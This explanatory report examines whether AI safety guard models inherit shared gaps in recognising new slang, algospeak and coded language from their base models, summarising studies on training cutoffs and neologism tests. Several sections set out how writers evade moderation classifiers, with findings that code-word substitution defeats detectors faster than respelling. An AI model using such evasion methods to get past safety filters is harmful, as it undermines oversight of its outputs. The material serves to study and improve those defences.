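# Whether AI safety guard models share gaps on new slang, coded language and recent harms

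## How guard models are built and what they could inherit

A guard model is a classifier that reads what people send to an AI system, or what the system answers, and labels it safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use guards to block harmful requests before they reach the main model, harmful answers before they reach the user, or both. Most open guards are themselves language models. A developer takes an existing general language model, the base model, and trains it further on a smaller set of labelled examples, a step known as fine-tuning. Meta, Google, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI have released such guards, which they built from only a few families of base model.

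People who want to get past a filter often avoid plain words. They use their own group's slang, or algospeak, wording chosen so that human readers understand it but moderation software doesn't. New drugs, extremist groups and kinds of abuse also keep appearing, with names that aren't in older text. Guard models may miss such material, and different guards may miss the same items, which matters to anyone who runs two so that one can catch what the other misses. They may share these gaps because their base models lacked the same knowledge. Evidence for one of these three possibilities is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

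### From a message to a verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) described a design that Meta has kept in later versions and that NVIDIA follows closely. Each time the guard runs, it receives one block of text containing a numbered list of harm categories, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the AI's answer, the conversation itself, and a description of the output format. The guard then continues the text with its verdict, as any language model would. It outputs either "safe", or "unsafe" and a second line with the codes of the violated categories. In the template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, S9 stands for indiscriminate weapons and S10 for hate. Because the list is ordinary text, an operator can reword it or add a category without retraining the guard.

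The Llama Guard paper gives an example in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and an AI suggests stealing one from the zoo. The question is classified as safe and the answer as unsafe, under "criminal planning".

Behind the verdict is a number. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and Llama Guard's score is the probability of "unsafe" as the first token of its output. The operator picks a threshold. Google's team, in *ShieldGemma* (2024), used a variant that asks about one policy at a time and expects "Yes" (a violation) or "No". The score is

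p = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

where LL is the log-likelihood of the token, and T and α are settings that soften the score. With T = 1 and α = 0, the values Google used for its main results, p is just the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The highest score across all the policies becomes the overall score.

The guard has only its trained weights and the text it is given to interpret an unfamiliar term, because this procedure has no step for looking words up.

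### How researchers score a guard

Take 200 messages, 50 harmful and 150 harmless, and a guard that flags 40 of the harmful ones and 15 of the harmless ones.

- Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags: 40/50, or 80%. The other ten are misses, also known as false negatives.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags: 15/150, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly harmful: 40/55, or about 73%.
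- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.80 × 0.727 / (0.80 + 0.727), or about 76%.

Suppose five of the 50 harmful messages contain a slang term from this year, and the guard misses all five. Its recall on new slang is zero, but its overall recall is still 80%. A guard can therefore score reasonably well on a general benchmark while missing every harmful message that uses new slang.

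F1 also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless messages. If the same guard screens 1,500 harmless messages instead of 150, it wrongly flags 150 of the 1,500, and precision falls to 21% and F1 to 33%.

Published figures vary just as much. Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of Meta's model card (the fact sheet that developers publish with a model), reports a recall of 69%, a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61% for Llama Guard 4 on AI answers in English. That recall is four points higher than Llama Guard 3's on the same in-house test, which puts Llama Guard 3 at about 65%. But Meta's model card for the older guard, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, reports a recall of 93% on English answers. The test sets differ, and the newer card gives every harm category equal weight, so the recall figures are hard to interpret without knowing how each was measured.

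### What each stage of training can teach about a word

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. It learns what a word means from the contexts the word appears in, so it learns a term used in thousands of forum posts better than one used in a handful. The training cutoff is the date after which the collection contains little or no text. OpenRouter, a service that hosts models, lists August 2024 as the knowledge cutoff of Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025. The guard's general vocabulary was therefore already eight months out of date at release, and is more than two years out of date for anyone still running it in December 2026.

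Old words with new meanings seem harder for a guard model to catch than newly coined words. A coined word reaches the model as an odd string of fragments, which may mark it as unusual, while an old word still has a harmless meaning that the model can apply.

Fine-tuning mostly teaches a model the output format, the categories and where to draw the line between safe and unsafe content. It can also teach a word that appears in the labelled examples, but the datasets are small. Inan and colleagues built the first Llama Guard with 13,997 annotated prompts and responses, and held back a quarter of them for evaluation. Only 89 of the prompts concerned suicide or self-harm, and only 566 concerned controlled substances, which is too few to cover the range of drug slang. Google trained ShieldGemma on 10,500 examples, mostly synthetic and in English.

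Later datasets are far bigger, though size helps less than one might hope. The Qwen team at Alibaba used more than 1.19 million samples (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). For variety, the team drew up keywords for each harm category and had language models write prompts around each one. A term that was neither on the list nor known to those models gets in only by chance. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) produced the 386,661 samples behind NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard v3 by adapting an English dataset to other cultures and then translating it into eight languages. The adaptation is done in English, so, as they note, "linguistic aspects are not explicitly covered". This method brings in local names, foods and festivals but mostly misses local slang.

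NVIDIA's fine-tuning also leaves the base model almost unchanged. According to NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3* (2025), the company froze the base and trained small add-on matrices, of rank 8, in two places per layer. That comes to roughly 3.4 million trainable weights beside 8 billion frozen ones, or about 0.04%. This is plenty to learn a labelling policy, but it is such a small share that most of the guard's information about word meanings plausibly comes from the base.

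The guards that matter for the evidence are these:

| Guard | Developer | Base model | Release or paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI and partners | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | June 2024 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma 2, instruction-tuned (2B, 9B, 27B) | July 2024 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Llama 4 Scout, pruned to 12B | April 2025 |
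| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | October 2025 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen3, instruction-tuned (0.6B, 4B, 8B) | October 2025 |
| DuoGuard | Deng and colleagues | Qwen2.5 (main version) | February 2025 |
| PolyGuard | Kumar and colleagues | Qwen2.5 or Ministral, by version | April 2025 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | gpt-oss (20B, 120B) | October 2025 |

The first six rows list the base models reported in the developers' own papers and model cards. The last three are based on general descriptions of these guards, so they are somewhat less reliable.

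Guard models that the table lists with the same base can start from different versions of it. Llama Guard 3 starts from the plain pretrained Llama 3.1, while Nemotron v3 starts from the version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Llama Guard 4 is based on Llama 4 Scout, which routes each token through one shared block of weights and a selection from sixteen specialised blocks. According to Meta's model card, reproduced in NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, Meta deleted all sixteen specialised blocks, kept the shared one and did no further pretraining. This may well mean that Llama Guard 4 recognises fewer words than Scout. A shared brand name does not guarantee a shared base either, since NVIDIA built its later Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety on Google's Gemma 3.

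### Three causes of a miss

A guard model may miss a harmful request if it hasn't learned the specialist meaning of a term. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction a lender makes to an asset's value to allow for risk, so the user is asking for help with misrepresentation. A guard that has learned only the everyday meaning of "haircut" would judge the request harmless.

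Alternatively, the base model has learned the meaning but the guard does not act on it. Many language models could explain that a "five-finger discount" is shoplifting. A guard fine-tuned from such a model might still allow a request for tips on getting one if every example of theft in its fine-tuning data used words like "steal" and "rob". The haircut example may also belong here, because the financial sense has been in textbooks for decades. Choi and colleagues use it to illustrate what a general guard would probably miss, but they did not check whether any base model can explain that sense.

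A guard's threshold for calling content unsafe can affect its scores considerably. The Qwen team found that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made their guard more permissive, moving some borderline items from unsafe to safe. Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the 8B version's average F1 on text prompts at 76.8% in strict mode and 84.2% in loose mode. Both modes use the same weights and therefore the same knowledge of words, so the difference comes only from how doubtful cases are treated.

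The remaining cause is the written policy. If no listed category covers a harm, "safe" is the correct output. Inan and colleagues trained their model to behave this way by deleting the violated categories from the list in some examples and changing the label to "safe". If "criminal planning" is not on the list, the advice to steal a tiger should pass. ShieldGemma's six harm types include nothing on fraud, so a polite scam letter breaks none of its rules. A guard can miss a harm that first appeared after its training cutoff for the same reason, even when it understands every word.

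Two checks help tell these causes apart. The first is to ask the base model what the term means, and the second is to give the guard the same request in plain language. If the base model cannot define the term and the guard flags the plain version, missing knowledge is the likely cause. If the base model defines the term correctly and the guard still flags only the plain version, the guard failed to use knowledge that the base model had. If the guard also passes the plain version, the problem is mainly the policy or the threshold, not the slang. A benchmark that reports only the share of slang items missed cannot distinguish these three causes.

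### The inheritance claim and its predictions

The inheritance claim is that guards share gaps because their base models lacked the same knowledge. Meta comes close to saying this in the model cards for Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, where it warns that performance "might be limited by its (pre-)training data" and that some categories may need up-to-date knowledge. Its examples of such categories are defamation, intellectual property and elections. It doesn't mention slang or new drugs, or compare its guards with other companies' guards.

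If the claim is right, three things should follow:

- Misses rise for terms newer than the base model's training cutoff.
- Guards with the same base miss the same items more often than guards with different bases do.
- Fine-tuning on other safety data does not close the gap.

There is already some reason to doubt a strong version of the inheritance claim. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained several base models on the same data. Mistral performed best, but by small margins, and they concluded that the training data mattered most. The scores from Zhu and colleagues tend to support this. Llama Guard 3 and Nemotron v3 both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, yet their average F1 scores on text prompts are 67.7% and 79.5%. PolyGuard's Qwen version, from a different model family, scores 79.8%, almost the same as Nemotron.

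These results are weaker evidence than they look. They come from general benchmarks, where most words are ordinary, so a base model's ignorance of new slang would barely change the average score. Equal scores also don't mean that two guards miss the same items. If each misses a fifth of the harmful items, their misses could overlap completely or not at all. The results do undermine the idea that the base model determines how good a guard is overall.

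Guards also share much besides their base models, which is a more awkward problem for the claim. Prompts from Anthropic's public harmlessness datasets went into the first Llama Guard, WildGuard and the pool from which Google drew ShieldGemma's examples. Meta reused that English data for Llama Guard 3, then added Llama Guard 3's data to the training data for Llama Guard 4. Language models also do much of the labelling. GPT-4 labelled data for WildGuard, several Qwen models did so for Qwen3Guard, and a jury that included PolyGuard-Qwen and an earlier NVIDIA guard did so for Nemotron v3. If a labelling model misinterprets a term, every guard trained on its labels can learn the mistake, whatever its base model. Choi and colleagues chose labelling models from three different developers to make it less likely that all three would misinterpret the same technical term.

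Each prediction needs a careful comparison before it can support the claim that guards inherit gaps from their base models. New words are also rare, so a rise in misses after the training cutoff supports the claim only if equally rare older terms cause fewer misses. Overlap in misses between guards with the same base counts only after allowing for shared training data and for items that are hard for all guards. If a guard improves after fine-tuning on examples that contain the missing terms, that fits the claim, because the examples supply what the base lacked. If it improves just as much on those terms after fine-tuning on safety data that never mentions them, the base had probably already learned them.

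## Field studies of how people code their speech online

Whether a guard model can interpret a coded message depends partly on how the writer coded it. Much of what researchers know about how people code their speech builds on interviews that Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug conducted with 19 TikTok creators in June and July 2022. To find interviewees, they compiled 70 examples of algospeak from news articles and social media posts, searched TikTok for each term, and invited people who had used it in its coded sense. The interviewees made videos about subjects such as sex education, pole dancing, books and daily life.

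The creators had worked out by trial and error what TikTok seemed to restrict. Most believed that software looked for keywords in captions, hashtags and on-screen text, so they changed the words there first. Many also thought that codes stopped working over time. One sex educator expected the system to learn eventually that "seggs" means sex. New words such as "unalive" (to kill, or to die by suicide) seemed to work better than old words respelled with digits or punctuation.

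These are the creators' impressions of a system they could not inspect, but some firmer evidence suggests that TikTok was catching up. The researchers' searches for three of the 70 terms returned no videos, only reminders of the platform's rules or a crisis line number.

### Algospeak and its neighbours

Algospeak is meant for a broad human audience. Leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, uses some of the same tricks, but it began on bulletin boards and in online gaming as a joke at the expense of newcomers. In-group slang marks who belongs and shuts other people out, whether or not a filter is in use. A dogwhistle addresses two human audiences at once. *Stronger Together* (2025) describes it as indirect political language that wins support from one group without provoking another.

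One expression can serve several of these purposes. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) studied more than two million Instagram posts from a community that promotes eating disorders in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*. They treat the community's unusual spellings as a way to build solidarity and stand apart from outsiders, but respelled tags also got around Instagram's search bans.

### What a reader needs to recover the meaning

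Respelling changes the form of a word, as in "seggs" for "sex". A reader can usually sound it out or recognize the word despite the symbols, and a language model can often do the same without having met the term before. Substitution gives an existing word a new sense, as when "accountant" stands for sex worker. The word's form doesn't hint at that sense, so the reader needs a revealing sentence or outside knowledge. Coinages vary in how much their form reveals. "Unalive" is made of familiar parts, while the street name of a new drug may give no clue to its meaning.

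*Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak* (Fillies and Paschke, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 69 of the 70 TikTok terms. GPT-4 decoded all 17 respellings that produced a non-word, all three paraphrases (a class that includes "unalive"), five of the seven repurposed words and about 60% of the emoji. Overall it decoded 79.4% of the terms, which rose to 98.5% when the prompts for the terms it had missed included an example sentence. But each prompt told GPT-4 that the term stood for something else and usually hinted at how, whereas a guard model has to detect coded language without that help.

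*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested that noticing step on 2,000 English posts collected from TikTok and Bluesky between October 2025 and May 2026. Two annotators marked the coded expressions. GPT-5.4 then classified each post by whether it contained one, first with a basic prompt and then with a prompt that described 11 ways of coding meaning. The table gives the share of coded posts that GPT-5.4 caught for five of those ways.

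| How the writer coded the meaning | Posts | Basic prompt | Prompt with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered characters | 151 | 80% | 94% |
| Similar sound | 331 | 65% | 76% |
| Cipher or other fixed rule | 63 | 59% | 95% |
| Existing word, number or phrase with an agreed new sense | 128 | 56% | 71% |
| New word built from recognisable parts | 56 | 52% | 82% |

GPT-5.4 caught nearly all the ciphers once the prompt described them, so most of its earlier misses there came from failing to check for ciphers rather than from an inability to detect them. Existing signs with new meanings remained the hardest of all 11 types. This would be expected if the model had never learned some of those meanings, but Firoozfar and colleagues did not ask it to define them. The gains may look larger than they are, because the longer prompt describes the same categories used to break down the scores.

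Coded language may be easier for models to detect in English than in other languages. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.4 picked out 48% of the individual coded expressions in the English posts but only 12% of those in a set of Chinese Google Maps reviews. The two sets also differ in subject, so the gap may not be due to language alone.

### The trade-off between legibility and detection

Disguising a message more heavily may get it past more filters, but fewer readers will understand it. Erika Marzano, audience manager at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, explains in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that her team uses symbols, numbers and asterisks on TikTok but avoids substitute words because they can be specific to one language, culture or group.

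Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, turned this tension into a model. Let d be how heavily the writer alters the message. The share of readers who still recover its meaning, U(d), falls along an S-shaped curve:

U(d) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

β is the amount of alteration at which half the readers can no longer understand the message, and α sets how steeply understanding falls. The chance that a filter flags the message, D(d), also falls as d increases. The writer does best at the d that makes U(d) × (1 − D(d)) largest. If 70% of readers understand a wording and the filter flags it 40% of the time, the product is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

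Majority Understandable Modulation is the most a message can be altered before most readers stop understanding it, even though further changes would still help it evade the filter. People who share many references can follow heavier coding, so their limit is higher (a larger β).

To test the model, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. GPT-4o picked the words that most clearly marked each sentence as misinformation, and a researcher progressively altered those words at five levels with seven strategies, producing 700 items. The team then measured how well seven language models could detect the misinformation and restore the original words.

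Code words evaded detection fastest. GPT-4o-mini missed half the sentences after about 2.7 replacements (an appendix table gives 3.7), and the other six models did so after 1.7 to 2.7. Respelling words with odd characters barely worked. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of those sentences at the heaviest level, and six of the seven models flagged more than half at every level.

When a sentence contained just one code word, GPT-4o-mini recovered the original word in only 40% of cases, but it still flagged most of these sentences as misinformation, evidently because the rest of the sentence was enough. A guard may therefore cope with one unknown term in an otherwise plain request but fail when most of the revealing words are coded.

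The results also bear on whether different models fail alike. Llama 3.1 8B, from the same family as the base models of Llama Guard 3 and Nemotron Safety Guard v3, reached the halfway point at 2.7 code words, and Ministral 8B reached it at 2.6. Fillies and colleagues concluded that the choice of strategy mattered more than the choice of model. But models with similar thresholds could still miss different sentences. The comprehension figures for Ministral and Qwen are identical to four decimal places for five of the seven strategies, which looks more like a mistake in the tables than evidence of shared errors.

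The experiment's biggest weakness is that it had no human participants. Algospeak relies on human readers understanding terms that the software does not recognize, and the experiment could not measure that gap because every comprehension score came from a language model. A coded request to a chatbot has no human audience, and it works only if the main model interprets it correctly and the guard does not. If the main model is larger or newer than its guard, it may well recognize terms that the guard misses.

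In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, Agarwal and Falade (2026) studied the role of readers' knowledge in recognising toxic algospeak, coded language that conveys harm while evading detection. They analysed 13,780 posts from 721,236 Reddit climate discussions, selecting those that scored at least 0.60 on a measure of evasion. They found that readers in general could recognise euphemistic labels, but recognising misused scientific jargon took expertise. Expert recognition was associated with a 16.5% reduction in harm, and general recognition with no reduction.

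A language model rated the harm in that study, and its ratings agreed substantially with those of experts (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The selected posts are about 1.9% of the total, but this is not an estimate of how common toxic algospeak is, because the share depends on the threshold and leaves out any evasion the score doesn't detect. The jargon finding is more relevant to guards, which face the same problem with terms like the financial "haircut".

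### What spreads gets written down

A code that must reach a broad audience has to be easy to learn, and people who learn it tend to explain it to others. Steen and colleagues could build their list from news articles and posts because journalists and users had already published the meanings. iMEdD Lab's *How journalism tiptoes around algospeak’s grocery store* describes the terms spreading from creators into journalism. Khan, Gugliotta and colleagues (2026) have released a multilingual lexicon in *A New Semantic Artifact Based Framework for Studying and Documenting Algospeak*.

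Later models can learn from all of this text. Fillies and Paschke thought that press coverage of terms from 2022 plausibly explained why GPT-4 knew them, and that it might do worse on more recent ones. If they are right, algospeak is hardest for guards when it is new, and famous terms are a poor test of whether guards understand coded speech. In-group slang could stay obscure for much longer, since its users have no reason to explain it to outsiders.

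Base models from different companies probably learn from much of the same public web, so they would tend to know the same famous terms and lack the same obscure ones. Guards built on different base models could therefore share gaps, which complicates the inheritance claim.

How quickly people replace a term is harder to establish. The best record comes from Instagram, which restricted searches for several tags that promoted eating disorders. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had switched to respelled versions of the restricted tags, and that the respellings grew more complex over time. Stewart and colleagues also found that respelling became more frequent. By 2018, according to *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018), users were avoiding hashtags and other textual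 clues altogether. Updating a text classifier's vocabulary would not help it detect such posts.

That sequence took years. Recent accounts suggest a faster pace. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes in-group language, sounds and images in this community as changing rapidly, and Scientific American's *The Internet Is Making Us Fluent in Algospeak* says new slang appears "at a breakneck pace". Neither gives a rate. Some terms clearly last, since *Stronger Together* still used "unalive" and "seggs" as examples in 2025, three years after Steen and colleagues listed them. None of these studies measured how long a typical term survives, so they don't show how often a guard would need updating.

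### Harmless speakers use the same codes

Steen and colleagues' interviewees mostly used algospeak to discuss subjects that TikTok's rules allow. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, had a video removed for harassment after writing the word "harassment" in it, but a partly masked spelling stayed up. Nine of the 19 interviewees felt that moderation was biased against marginalised groups they belonged to or supported, including Black, gay and disabled people. A companion paper, *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023), adds that algospeak helps creators avoid penalties but often gets in the way of making good content.

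For *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, Yates (2024) interviewed the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun, who calls it "linguistic self-censorship" when people code their speech to avoid suppression. News organisations do this too. Marzano says TikTok sometimes flags Deutsche Welle's reports on drug policy or extremism almost immediately.

These studies don't show what share of coded speech is harmless. Steen and colleagues excluded videos showing graphic violence, crime or extremism when they recruited, so their sample leans towards harmless speakers. Harmful communities also use codes. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) reports that posts under the respelled tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than the wider eating disorder community did. Even so, helping some of these writers may have been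 more appropriate than removing their posts, and Chancellor suggested keeping the tags searchable and showing links to support organisations.

A guard that treated every coded message as a violation would catch the harmful ones but also block the harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 coded messages were harmful, the guard would have 100% recall but only 10% precision, because it would wrongly block the other 900. Some of the people who wrote those messages may not be hiding anything, because words like "unalive" have become ordinary vocabulary for many users.

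Telling the two groups apart takes more than decoding. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* points out that platform rules often depend on what the author intended, while detection models are typically not designed to capture intent. Firoozfar and colleagues propose that one system spot and decode the hidden expression, and that a separate model or a human reviewer judge its target, context and potential harm. They have not yet tested the second step.

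## Vocabulary tests before and after the training cutoff

The inheritance claim assumes that general language models lack words newer than their training cutoff. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested this on 21 models with 4,271 new Korean words, each labelled with the year of its first recorded use. It scored each model separately on words from before and after that model's cutoff. None of the five earlier benchmarks in the paper's comparison separates scores this way.

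### Korean words on either side of the cutoff

Most of the words (2,954) come from books by lexicographers. Software found the rest by searching 12.8 million documents and a large set of web results for unfamiliar forms, and language models then checked each candidate against dated examples. One entry is *gapbunssa*, a word for a sudden awkward silence, formed from one syllable of each of three words.

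In the main test, each model had to define words first recorded in 2020 or later without any context. It could answer "don't know", which counted as wrong. In a second test, the model also saw one real sentence containing the word. In a third, it had to choose which of four words filled a gap in a sentence. A language model from a different developer graded the definitions, and it agreed with a human grader 89% of the time on whether a definition was exactly right.

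The table gives the share of correct answers for words from before and after each model's cutoff.

| Models | Word alone, before / after | With one sentence, before / after | Choice of four, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 proprietary models (mean) | 34.7% / 11.1% | 51.7% / 31.2% | 91.1% / 83.3% |
| 8 open-weight models (mean) | 11.1% / 1.1% | 31.4% / 15.3% | 76.5% / 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.0% / 0.8% | 26.4% / 17.1% | 73.3% / 56.2% |
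| Qwen3 8B | 4.0% / 0.0% | 29.7% / 15.7% | 75.9% / 62.7% |

The first column supports the assumption. Proprietary models defined about a third of the older words but only a ninth of the newer ones. Errors in dating the words don't explain the gap, because proprietary models still averaged about 10% when Kim and colleagues counted only words that appeared at least a year after the cutoff.

Even that figure probably overstates what the models had learned. Proprietary models defined 19.5% of the newer words whose parts reveal the meaning, but only 1.9% of those whose parts do not. They seem to have inferred most of their correct answers from the words' parts, which would rarely be possible with the street name of a drug.

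The two Qwen rows matter most for guards, because Qwen2.5 underlies DuoGuard and one version of PolyGuard, and Qwen3 8B underlies the largest Qwen3Guard. Qwen2.5 7B defined two of 241 newer words, and Qwen3 8B none of 190. But Qwen3 8B also failed on 96% of the older words. For a model this small, the cutoff is a minor part of the problem, since it couldn't define most of the new vocabulary of the previous five years either. (Some of the "older" words may really be newer than its training text, because Alibaba publishes no cutoff for these models and Kim and colleagues used the release month.)

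Korean is also hard for these models. Qwen3 8B defined 29% of new expressions on a Chinese benchmark, compared with 4% on the Korean one. Some of its Korean failures may be cautious "don't know" answers, so the 4% may understate its vocabulary.

### Why models learn new words late

A model's knowledge of new words declines gradually, starting years before its training cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol defined 71% of the words that lexicographers had recorded for 2020, 46% for 2023 and 41% for 2024, although its cutoff is February 2026 and its training text could have contained all of them.

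Kim and colleagues also tested words from each model's own cutoff year. The five models they plotted defined only 13–30% of these words, and they treat this narrow range as a pattern that holds regardless of a model's overall ability. The pattern looks less regular in their appendix, where the share for the 11 proprietary models with a published cutoff ranges from 0.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 30% for Gemini 3 Flash, with a mean of 14%. For anyone running a guard model, the more useful finding is that none of the 11 defined even a third of the words from its last year of training.

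One likely reason is that little text contains a word in its first year. In Kim and colleagues' document collection, words up to a year old at the cutoff appeared in a median of six documents, compared with 14 for words at least five years old. Words with more mentions tended to get better definitions, but after the researchers controlled for mentions, each additional year of age still added about 3.5 percentage points. This is close to comparing new words with equally rare older ones, which is how the inheritance claim should be tested. The comparison is only approximate because the collection is a stand-in for training data that they could not inspect, and because the analysis pools five recent models and covers only words from before the cutoff.

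A model's stated training cutoff can be misleading. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that a model has learned best. They collected monthly copies of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well models predicted the text of each copy. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, yet the model predicted versions from 2019 best. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from versions earlier than 2023.

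Cheng and colleagues traced the lag to two causes. New web crawls contain a lot of old text, and the software meant to remove duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. But for New York Times articles, which mostly stay unchanged after publication, the effective cutoffs of the models they tested matched the stated ones.

A newly coined word is more like a news article because no older text contradicts it. An old word with a new sense is closer to the Wikipedia case, since years of text with the ordinary meaning outweigh a few recent examples. If so, the effective cutoff could be earlier for repurposed words than for coined ones, though Cheng and colleagues did not test words.

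*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured when models' knowledge ends by asking them 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looking for dates at which answer quality dropped sharply. Several of the tested models belong to families that developers have used to build guards.

| Model | Guard from the same model or family | Stated cutoff | Measured drop or drops |
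|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | December 2023 | March 2023 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Llama Guard 4 | August 2024 | January 2023, March 2024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | August 2024 | January 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-safeguard | July 2024 | July 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard | July 2024 | September 2023 |

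By this measure, Nemotron Safety Guard v3's knowledge was about two and a half years out of date when NVIDIA released it in October 2025. The measured dates are rough for small models. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.56 out of 2 before its scores dropped, and it declined to answer more than half of the questions. The 70B version, with the same stated cutoff, showed some knowledge up to September 2023, so the measured date depends on model size as well as training data. Pęzik and colleagues found no drop for a 7B version of Qwen2.5 because it answered almost nothing correctly for any year.

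### What one sentence of context adds

A guard model reads whole messages, so defining a word on its own is harder than its real job. When proprietary models saw each word in one sentence, they defined 31% of the words newer than their training cutoff, 20 points more than when they saw the words alone. The two tests covered somewhat different sets of words, but the gain remains when Kim and colleagues count only words that a model had failed to define alone. Given one sentence, proprietary models defined 40% of those words if they were older than the cutoff and 26% if they were newer.

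Choosing among four words was far easier. Proprietary models picked correctly 86% of the time even for words they could not define. But in this test a model can find the right answer by ruling out the other options, and a guard never gets a list of options.

The second test is the closest to what a guard does, though a guard's task is easier in some ways and harder in others. A guard doesn't need an exact definition. It may be enough to recognize that a word refers to an illegal drug without knowing which one. When proprietary models saw a sentence containing a word they couldn't define on its own, they defined it exactly 37.5% of the time and at least partly correctly 70.5% of the time. However, the grader's "partly correct" category includes definitions that refer to the wrong thing, and a guard that confused a drug with a legal supplement would still miss the harm.

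In other respects the guard's job is harder. The test prompt points to the unfamiliar word, but a guard has to notice it, and GPT-5.4's difficulty in picking out coded posts suggests that this is hard. Kim and colleagues also took their sentences from news articles, books and other existing text, much of it written for a general audience. Someone hiding the meaning of a request will probably leave fewer clues. A guard that checks the AI's answer as well as the user's message may do better, since the answer can state plainly what the message left coded.

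Earlier work on English slang found that how a model uses context matters a great deal. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SLANG*, selected 408 recent Urban Dictionary entries that the models were unlikely to have seen, and gave each model the phrase with a usage example. Asked directly, GPT-4 explained 47% of the phrases acceptably and Mistral-7B, a version of which underlies WildGuard, explained 43%. The researchers then used a procedure in four steps:

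1. The model interprets the phrase in its context.
2. It guesses the meaning again with the phrase hidden.
3. It guesses once more after the other names and things in the example have been changed.
4. It combines the three interpretations.

GPT-4 scored 88% with this procedure and Mistral-7B scored 76%. These scores are not comparable with KoAGE's, because Mei and colleagues counted any explanation as correct if it was close enough to the reference on a similarity measure.

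They also rewrote the examples so that each phrase meant something entirely different. GPT-4's score on direct questions fell from 47% to 21%, while the four-step procedure still scored 85%. When asked directly, the model apparently relied on what the phrase appeared to mean, even when the context indicated otherwise. Guards that give their verdict in the first token may have the same problem, because they can't work through a phrase in steps first.

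Web search helps models define a new word more than seeing it in a single sentence does. Kim and colleagues tested three recent models on words newer than their training cutoffs. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 11% with the word alone, 42% with a sentence and 65% with search. The scores were 23%, 42% and 70% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 15%, 17% and 52% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. These figures are uncertain because each model was tested on only 46 to 55 words. The models still gave no exact definition for nine of the 46 words that were new to all three. A guard model could benefit from search only if an operator added a search step.

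### English and Chinese tests

On NEO-BENCH, the first large English test, models with later cutoffs also did better. Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms*, collected 2,505 words and phrases that became popular around 2020–2023, such as "doomscrolling" and "stablecoin". The oldest models tested, including T5 and GPT-J, defined only 12% of the terms on average.

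Their translation experiment isolates the effect of a single new word. They took 100 English sentences, each containing a new word, and made a copy of each that replaced the new word with an ordinary one that fitted the context. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three commercial translation systems translated 34–47% of the originals into Chinese correctly, compared with 67–73% of the copies.

Gaps in vocabulary explained only some of GPT-4's poor translations. It answered every knowledge question correctly for 64 of the 100 words, yet it produced good translations for only 53% of the sentences containing those 64 words. For the 13 words with its weakest results on the knowledge questions, it produced good translations for 31% of the sentences. A model can evidently answer questions about a word correctly and still handle the word badly in another task, and a guard model might do the same.

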